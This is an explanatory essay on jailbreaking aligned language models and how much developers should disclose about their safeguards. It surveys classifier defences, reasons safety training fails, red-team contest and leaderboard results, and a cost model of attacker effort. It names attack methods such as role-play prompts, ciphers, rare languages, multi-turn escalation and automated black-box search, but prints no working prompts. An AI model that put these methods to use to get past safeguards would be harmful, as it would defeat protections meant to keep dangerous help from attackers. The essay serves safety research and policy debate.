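# Jailbreaking aligned language models, and how much developers should disclose about their safeguards

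## What is a jailbreak, and what safeguards does it have to pass?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on vast amounts of writing, and much of what the models learn can be used for harm as well as good. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests and add further checks outside the model. All of these measures are called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

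The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. It became familiar when owners of Apple devices removed the manufacturer's restrictions to install software from outside Apple's store, according to *Ob ChatGPT oder Claude*, an explainer from the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk. Some people say "bypass" instead. Anthropic uses the two words as synonyms in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of how one of its models went offline in June 2026 and came back on 1 July.

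### The basic terms

Suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer who finds wording that makes the chatbot name the murderer has jailbroken it. The jailbreak is narrow if it works for only one novel, and universal if it works for nearly every novel in the shop.

Researchers define "universal" differently. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's first paper on the filters described below, reserve the term for a method that works reliably on the vast majority of queries in one domain, such as chemical weapons, and that draws out highly detailed answers. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from CNAS, a Washington think tank, a jailbreak is universal if the same added text works across many different requests, perhaps in unrelated domains, and the answers need not be detailed. An attack that gets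 vague answers to every test question would not be universal under the first definition but might well be under the second, so the meaning of a developer's report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak depends on which definition the developer used.

Uplift is what a person can do with the model's help that they couldn't do with other available tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have given attackers uplift. The same output today would give them none, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

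Uplift also explains why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process needs reliable answers, because he can't check them himself, and that these answers must be specific enough to act on and cover most of the steps. A narrow jailbreak may help him with one step but not the next.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The bookshop's customer, who can only type questions and read replies, is making a black-box attack. A rival who knows everything about the system, including its internal design, training data and weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training), can make a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, adds a "gray-box" range for attackers who know part of the system, such as its architecture but not its weights. NIST wrote these definitions for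 predictive systems such as image and spam classifiers, but they fit language models well enough. Much of the argument about disclosure concerns this middle range, because a developer who publishes a filter's design but keeps its weights private gives every reader slightly more knowledge than a black-box attacker has.

An adaptive attack is one designed to beat a particular defence. If a customer learns that the bookshop's filter looks for characters' names, and words her questions to avoid them, her attack is adaptive. She could have learned this from a published description or by trial and error, and a large part of the dispute over disclosure is about how much effort the description saves her.

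Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission. The bookshop might invite some sharp readers to try to extract endings from its chatbot before it opens to the public. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *Issue Brief* describes red-teaming as a structured search for harmful capabilities, outputs and threats to infrastructure. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022 and ended up with 41, in fields from nuclear risk to education.

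People often group jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material that the model reads. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot summarises a publisher's web page, and someone has hidden an instruction in the page to recommend that publisher's books to everybody. The attack misleads the customer, who has done nothing wrong. NIST accordingly lists direct prompting and indirect prompt injection as separate classes of attack. Both are possible because, as the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel explained to Deutschlandfunk, the model receives the developer's rules and the user's input alike as text. The damage from either attack depends on what the model can access. Kumari, in *Explained*, a primer for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, points out that a manipulated model with access to company records or software tools can do harm well beyond an improper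 answer.

The other practice close to jailbreaking is extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business places before every conversation. A customer who gets the chatbot to recite the shop's rules still doesn't know who did it. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent this and publishes its own system prompts.

### One refused request, layer by layer

Now suppose a user asks a commercial model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model ought to refuse this request.

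The first safeguard is safety training. After its initial training, a model has broad abilities but no built-in tendency to refuse requests. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, then reward the answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying a set of written principles. The model will then normally decline to write ransomware, but it keeps the underlying capability, so a reworded request can sometimes still succeed. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data, but much of that material has legitimate uses, and a model may piece together what is missing from harmless parts.

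The next safeguard is an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores the request before an answer appears. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and what to restrict. In their chemical-weapons example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes many sample requests and answers for each category. The developers then translate and paraphrase these samples to vary them, and train the classifier on the result. When a new threat appears, the developers can revise the list and generate new examples.

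A classifier returns a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks. Requests for ransomware score above any sensible threshold, but a strict threshold also produces false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives so that fewer dangerous requests slip through. It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. After blocking a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback. Anthropic also uses the margin to define a third grade of jailbreak, "minor", below the narrow and the universal.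 A minor jailbreak gets through the classifier but reaches only requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it.

If the ransomware request somehow passes, a classifier on the output scores the answer while the model is still producing it. At each token (a word or piece of a word) the classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained estimates

p(full answer is harmful | the first *t* tokens)

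and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold. The user may see an opening sentence and then nothing. The cost of the two classifiers together was 23.7% more computing, plus refusals on a further 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took about 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, they added a lighter classifier in front, which screens everything and sends about a tenth of the traffic on to the exchange classifier. This first stage can tolerate more false alarms, since each one leads to a second check rather than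 a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's own internal activations and so adds almost no compute. That system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on live traffic. Anthropic took these measurements on its own product. They also concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which presumably come up less in ordinary work than computer security does, so I would expect a cybersecurity filter to flag a larger share.

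Access controls determine who may use which version of a model. They are needed for work such as penetration testing, where a client pays a specialist to break into the client's own network, but not for ransomware, which Anthropic prohibits outright in Fable 5. A penetration tester's request can look exactly like a criminal's. The difference is who is asking and under what authorisation, so developers verify identities and offer tiers of access. Anthropic built Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards, and released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Checking identity at scale is hard, though. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

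The last layer works after the conversation ends. Developers keep logs and search them for patterns that the live filters missed, such as a string of requests that look harmless one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company began with Fable 5 to require 30 days' retention of customer data for this purpose, a change that it admits has real downsides for its relationship with customers. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that extensive logging raises privacy concerns. Depending on how serious a discovery is, the developer may end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police.

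Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, stacked so that their holes rarely line up. The comparison works for accidents but slightly overstates the protection against attacks. If two filters each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one request in a hundred would get past both. But an attacker looks for inputs that both filters miss, so a patient one has a better chance than that. Most of the layers also run on the developer's own servers. Someone who runs a copy of the weights on his own machine can leave out the classifiers, identity checks and logs, and then has only the safety training to get past.

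### From role-play prompts to layered defences

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, jailbreaking it was trivial. The best-known early method, "Do Anything Now", was a role-play prompt that worked with almost any forbidden question, which made it universal in CNAS's sense. Developers responded with more safety training, and then with classifiers, bounties for outsiders who reported weaknesses, and tests by government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Attackers also changed their methods. Kumari recounts that in 2024 Microsoft researchers described a technique that reached restricted content through a series of innocent-looking questions, in fewer than ten exchanges. For their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming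 on its newest classifiers had found no universal jailbreak. A month later the UK institute published a stronger automated attack that needs only black-box access. In June, days after the release of Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the model offline until 1 July. Anthropic maintained throughout that the jailbreak was narrow.

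### What a developer could disclose

When a developer publicly explains a safeguard, everyone can read the explanation. A programmer whose debugging request was just blocked wants to know why, a researcher wants enough detail to test the developer's claims, and an attacker wants to know what to avoid. Cryptographers have long held that a sound system should remain secure after its design is published, but it is disputed whether this applies to language models. In practice, developers publish some details and withhold others. Sharma and colleagues print their constitutions in full in an appendix, but state in a footnote that they leave out certain details "to preserve system security".

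There are at least seven different things a developer could publish or withhold:

- The policy, meaning what the safeguard is supposed to block and allow. Anthropic has published such a list for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, in four categories from prohibited to benign. A penetration tester can see from it that the model will turn much of her work away. An attacker can see the same, and also which neighbouring activities these particular classifiers don't cover.
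- The training method and data, such as the use of a constitution to generate examples, or the examples themselves.
- The classifier's design or its weights. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, both of which the Frontier Model Forum cites, are classifiers whose weights anyone can download.
- The thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues report that they set some of theirs to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a research collection of real chatbot exchanges. This conveys how strict the filter is without giving the score at which it blocks.
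- Notices that the safeguard has acted, like the message Fable 5's users get when a request goes to Opus 4.8 instead.
- Test results, including how long red-teamers tried, what they achieved and how many harmless requests the safeguard blocked.
- Known failures. Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that beat their previous system, in the same paper that presents its replacement. Sharma and colleagues disclose a humbler fault: because of an error in the surrounding software, participants could receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it.

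## Why does safety training fail under attack, and how hard are today's models to jailbreak?

Safety training leaves a model able to write ransomware and only lowers the chance that it will. A jailbreak works where the training hasn't lowered that chance enough. Testers have needed between ten minutes and a hundred hours to find a jailbreak that works across a whole subject, depending on the model, the subject and their skill.

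### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The usual explanation of why such inputs exist dates from 2023, when Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt traced successful jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that there is now a large literature on attacks that exploit these weaknesses.

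Competing objectives arise because a model learns to continue a text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually don't conflict. The bookshop's chatbot, for example, refuses a customer who simply asks for the murderer's name. But suppose another customer explains that she teaches twelve-year-olds and has to know whether the last chapter is suitable for them. The chatbot's training to be helpful now favors answering, while its training to keep endings secret favors refusing, and the result depends on which influence is stronger for that particular wording. The developer adjusted the chatbot's weights on examples, few of which looked like this request, and no rule ensures that secrecy always wins.

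Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers less than a model's initial training. The initial training includes nearly every language, format and style that people write in, while safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in forms the developer thought of. If the bookshop trained its chatbot to refuse in English and German, a question in Welsh may still get an answer, because the chatbot learned to read Welsh but saw hardly any refusals in it. The shop can add Welsh examples, but attackers can then try another language, such as Breton.

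Greater ability can widen this gap. Zhu and colleagues audited transcripts from three of Anthropic's Claude models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. A question written in such a cipher could work as an attack on Opus but not on Haiku, which can't read it. So there is no good reason to expect models to become hard to jailbreak just by becoming more capable.

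### The first words of an answer

Because a language model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer | request) = p(token 1 | request) × p(token 2 | request, token 1) × p(token 3 | request, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Safety training could change the probability of every token in a response, but in practice it mostly changes those of the first few. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found this in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 models.

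To see why this is a weakness, suppose that the bookshop's chatbot opens 99% of its replies about endings with an apology, and that those replies never reveal the ending. Suppose also that the other 1% continue as they would have before the training, and that 90% of them name the murderer. The chatbot then reveals endings in only 0.9% of replies, so it does well in the shop's tests. But a customer who can make a reply open differently gets the name 90% of the time, because the training barely changed the words that follow such an opening. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine fully controls how its replies open.

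Researchers have since tried to make safety training affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across 200 unsafe answers, the staged method suppressed the unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. The advantage lasted well past the opening, and average suppression between the 20th and the 100th token rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Models trained this way also held up better against attacks that get past the first tokens.

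*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal activations distinguish it more and more clearly from a harmless one. The difference is faint at the ordinary words of the answer and shows up mainly when the researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn. Halfway through a harmful answer, the model therefore already has the information it needs to stop, but ordinary generation makes little use of it. Cunningham and colleagues got better results from ordinary words, using a probe that reads every layer of the model. They trained it on averages over neighbouring tokens. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with red-teamers, it did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

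### Why a learned boundary leaves errors to find

Deeper training moves the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses, but it doesn't make the boundary exact. Models and classifiers have a boundary fitted to their training examples, not a definition of "harmful", and there are always far more possible inputs than examples. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) calculated that 67 known jailbreak techniques combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, without varying the harmful request itself, so a boundary that is right about 99.9% of them would still be wrong about more than 100,000.

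A developer usually measures the average error, whereas an attacker needs only one input on the wrong side. If a filter misses one disguised request in a thousand, and each try is independent of the last, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which comes to 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. Real tries aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each reply will do better than the formula, and one whose account the developer closes after fifty blocked requests will do much worse.

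In February 2025 Anthropic pointed out that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier, and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. By June 2026 the company had built much stronger filters, but it still thought complete robustness was probably impossible for any AI model. That conclusion is based on a decade of failed attempts rather than a proof, but I know of no recent evidence against it.

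### What a filter costs

Filters also block harmless requests by mistake, and they do this far more often than they miss harmful ones. Suppose users send 10 million requests in a day, 100 of which are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It misses 1 harmful request and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 of the requests it blocks is harmful.

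The ratio is this lopsided because there are nearly 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more wrongful blocks than correct ones. Real error rates can be lower than in the example. The 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025 would mean about 38,000 wrongful blocks on our imaginary day, and the 0.05% of the January 2026 system would mean about 5,000. The earlier figure is uncertain because it represents just 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

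Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. Someone who uses the model to write birthday poems may never see one, while a toxicologist or a penetration tester regularly makes requests close to what the safeguards are meant to block. Automated work is also exposed because it involves so many requests. If wrongful blocks fell at random on 0.5% of requests, a coding assistant that sends 300 requests in an afternoon would have a 78% chance of running into at least one.

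A developer can make a filter miss fewer harmful requests by lowering the score at which it blocks, which creates a safety margin. Suppose a plain request for ransomware scores 0.95 out of 1, and a good disguise lowers that to 0.65. A filter that blocks everything above 0.7 lets the disguised request through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 stops it, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and those harmless requests are the safety margin.

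The margin also reduces what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. If a disguise lowers an ordinary debugging question's score from 0.55 to 0.45, the attacker gets past the filter but gains only some help with debugging. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this "minor" grade. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and conceded that this classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

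Suppose that, on the same imaginary day, a wider margin raises the share of harmful requests caught from 99% to 99.9% but doubles the rate of wrongful blocks to 1%. The filter now misses one harmful request every ten days instead of one a day, and it makes about 55,000 additional wrongful blocks for each additional harmful request it catches. That would be far too many for stopping a spam email but perhaps acceptable for stopping a biological weapon, which is why developers set their strictest filters in only a few subjects.

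### The contests against Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented measurements of a filter under attack are Anthropic's own. In the company's first contest, Sharma and colleagues challenged participants to make a model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak had to get all ten answered in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Of the 405 people invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate from the logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and when the researchers required roughly the full detail of an unguarded model, no participant got past six questions.

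That prototype resisted attacks partly because it refused a great many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the attempts' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to jailbreak it with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. By its count, 339 participants passed at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas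 a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in production it could have patched them or investigated the accounts that kept triggering them.

For the January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues ran similar contests against four successive systems. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it got all eight answered.

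| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

People who found universal jailbreaks against the oldest design reported taking an average of 27 hours. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, which includes the probe, and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

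The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of yielding one or none, so the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties along the way. The zero in the third row also excludes findings from outside the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts there did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

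### The same attacks on different companies' models

A company's tests of its own filters can't show how it compares with its competitors. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, set out to make that comparison in July 2026. Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 techniques from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and devised a few themselves. They usually adapted a technique rather than copying it, because developers patch the exact wording of widely shared attacks. They combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand.

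The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues eliminated the weak ones in stages. An attack first had to work on half of a sample of eight requests in an area, then on half of a fresh sample of 24. If it then worked on at least three quarters of all 72, they counted it as universal for that area.

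| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-picked attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the hand-picked attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one area. The hand-picked attacks succeeded more often than the random ones, but against much the same models and in much the same areas (the correlation was 0.93). So the red-teamer's experience mainly improved attacks on weaknesses that the random attacks had already exposed. In biology, ten of the hand-picked attacks were universal against Grok's previous version and none were against Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the new version did about as badly or worse.

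The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates the result for Grok by describing the $58 attack as working in every area tested, when the technical report requires success in only one. Checked against 600 human judgements, the automatic grader wrongly reported success in 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true counts of successful attacks are probably higher than reported. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the models' harmful answers were correct.

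Finding no successful attacks is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of tries. At that rate, about 300,000 attacks in a pool of 100 million would work. Timm and colleagues therefore treat passing their test as a minimal standard, not as proof that a model is secure.

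More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of 2 December 2026. Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack models without telling them which model they are facing. In its contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of participants succeeded even once.

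Gray Swan also runs a fixed set of attacks against each new model. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, 1.4% of attempts succeeded on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates count single successes, not universal jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after about 49 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon.

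### How long do experts need?

A team at the UK's AI Security Institute works almost entirely on finding universal jailbreaks, and measures its success by the working hours a jailbreak takes. In a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, team member Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. Davies called this real progress, but added that the team had still broken every model it had tried.

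He also showed that protection is uneven. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The difference between open and closed models matters more as open models get better. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's models in ability, but far behind them in safety.

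Davies credits the improvement in closed models to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to the models' growing intelligence. In a contest his institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were slightly harder to break, but capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). His explanation also fits the sharp differences in robustness between subjects within a single model. A model is presumably no more capable in biology than in other subjects, but its developer has worked harder on its biology safeguards.

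In later work on cybersecurity, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including those where the model works through many steps as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking the final safeguards.

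OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards as the company's most robust yet. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an analysis by the security vendor Penligent, the card also reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and added mitigations.

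Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5's return gives no figure comparable to the six hours for GPT-5.5. Anthropic says only that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak by 30 June 2026, three weeks after the model's first release, and that experts were still trying. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

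Safeguards may have improved even though breaking them took seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026. The tests covered different subjects, and Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders make progress. A safeguard that takes six hours to break with this year's methods might have lasted far longer against last year's.

### Why a model can resist public techniques and fall to experts

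FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The UK institute jailbroke both within hours. I think both results are right, and that they differ mainly because the two groups used different kinds of attack.

Timm and colleagues fixed all of their attacks in advance. A fixed attack can't adapt when it fails, so it succeeds only if it happens to hit an error in the boundary. Developers can also prepare for fixed attacks. Sharma and colleagues included known jailbreaking techniques in their classifiers' training data and used a language model to generate new variations. The safeguards on the best-defended models have therefore probably been trained on attacks similar to most public techniques.

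Experts can try an attack, see how the system responds, then change something and try again. They learn even from refusals, which help show where the boundary is. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a live target because running them across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They warn that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The 500 combinations hand-picked by an experienced red-teamer also failed against both of the strong models, apparently because his experience wasn't enough without the chance to revise them after seeing how each model replied.

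The difference may have other causes. The institute tested Sol before launch, while FAR.AI tested the released version, after OpenAI had dealt with the reported attacks. The institute also works closely with developers and may know things about a safeguard that the public doesn't, which may have helped. But neither can fully explain the difference, because automated attacks without inside knowledge also succeed, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the black-box attack that the UK institute published in February 2026. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran it against classifiers the company had deployed, and between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests got past, depending on the model.

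That result seems at odds with the 1,736 hours in which bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak. The two tests aren't equivalent, and an outsider who ran a long automated search would risk triggering the account monitoring that Anthropic describes. But I would give more weight to the automated result to judge what a well-resourced attacker could do, and more to the contests to judge what a determined amateur could do. For now, the best filters appear to stop nearly all amateurs and delay experts by some hours or days.

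### How much ability does a jailbroken model keep?

A jailbreak doesn't help an attacker much if the model's answer is bad. A complicated disguise that gets a request past a filter can also make the answer worse, an effect researchers call the "jailbreak tax". When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. If every effective jailbreak had this effect, developers could count the loss of quality as another layer of protection.

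Zhu and colleagues tested whether they can. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and applied them to five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly in biology. For each combination of jailbreak and question set they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a serious attacker would. They then calculated the relative loss:

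(score without jailbreak − score with jailbreak) ÷ score without jailbreak

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length. Much of the difference came from ciphers, which the stronger models could decode more easily. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. In a test of this method on Sonnet 4.5, the versions that were best at evading the classifier reduced answer quality no more than the others did.

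Jailbreaks still reduce performance in some cases. Across all the models, the loss was larger on GPQA Diamond, which demands long reasoning (21.8%), than on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall (12.0%). Zhu and colleagues suspect that decoding a disguised prompt competes with the reasoning and that small errors then accumulate, but they didn't test this. All of their models come from one company, and answering multiple-choice biology questions is much easier than helping someone build a working weapon.

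In a preliminary experiment they also gave an agentic task to a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, and a handful of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. The findings on GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that jailbreaks don't lower performance on long tasks in general, which matters because serious cyberattacks consist of many steps. The UK institute's jailbreaks supported long agentic work on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, as the trade news site Forkast also reports. According to Penligent, these jailbreaks appeared not to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks lowering performance when they argue that a model is safe to release.

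## What does an attacker gain from knowing how a safeguard works?

The best filters delay an expert by hours or days, and developers keep parts of the filters' design secret, hoping to lengthen the delay. That hope is reasonable, but researchers have hardly ever measured how much time a particular secret adds.

### The argument for secrecy

A developer can think secrecy worth having without believing that it makes a safeguard unbreakable. The strongest version of the argument claims much less:

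1. Every learned safeguard lets some harmful requests through, and its developer can't find all of them in advance.
2. An attacker has to search for them, and every failed attempt costs time and money and may get him caught.
3. Somebody who knows how the safeguard works needs fewer attempts.
4. Some attackers would pay the lower price but not the higher one.
5. The developer can explain the safeguard privately to testers it trusts, so a secret design can still face serious attacks before criminals try it.
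6. Once a detail is public, the developer can't take it back.

Therefore, where a successful attack could do enormous harm, the developer should withhold the details that would shorten the search.

The best support for the claim that knowing how a safeguard works shortens the search for a jailbreak comes from tests in which the attackers had that knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) its internal policy on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes, details of the safeguards' design and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. Real attackers would have none of these advantages. OpenAI reports that the access made the testing more efficient and exposed some failures that would have been much harder for outsiders to find.

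Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on the same day, 12 September 2025. It lists what the government testers received, including the architecture of the safeguards, their documented weaknesses, specific prohibited requests and live classifier scores. The documents helped the testers choose promising targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". UK AISI agreed that non-public tools and safeguard details had helped.

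Both companies have an interest in showing that outsiders would struggle, and neither gives a figure. They also gave the testers many things at once, so their accounts can't show how much time the policy document alone saved.

### A cost model

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, and the developer closes an account after 50 blocked requests. An attacker then needs about 10,000 attempts on average, and so about 200 accounts. If inside knowledge raises his success rate to one in 500, he needs about 500 attempts and ten accounts.

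In money, the average cost of a success is roughly

(1 / *p*) × (*q* + *a* / *k*)

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *q* is the price of a request, *a* is the cost of replacing a closed account and *k* is the number of blocked requests that the developer tolerates.

The automated attack in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* made 660,000 requests for about $330, or a twentieth of a cent each. If a new account costs $20 in fees and effort, the uninformed attacker pays about $4,005 per success and the informed one about $200. Only $5 of the $4,005 is for requests. If the developer never closed any accounts, inside knowledge would therefore save the attacker less than $5.

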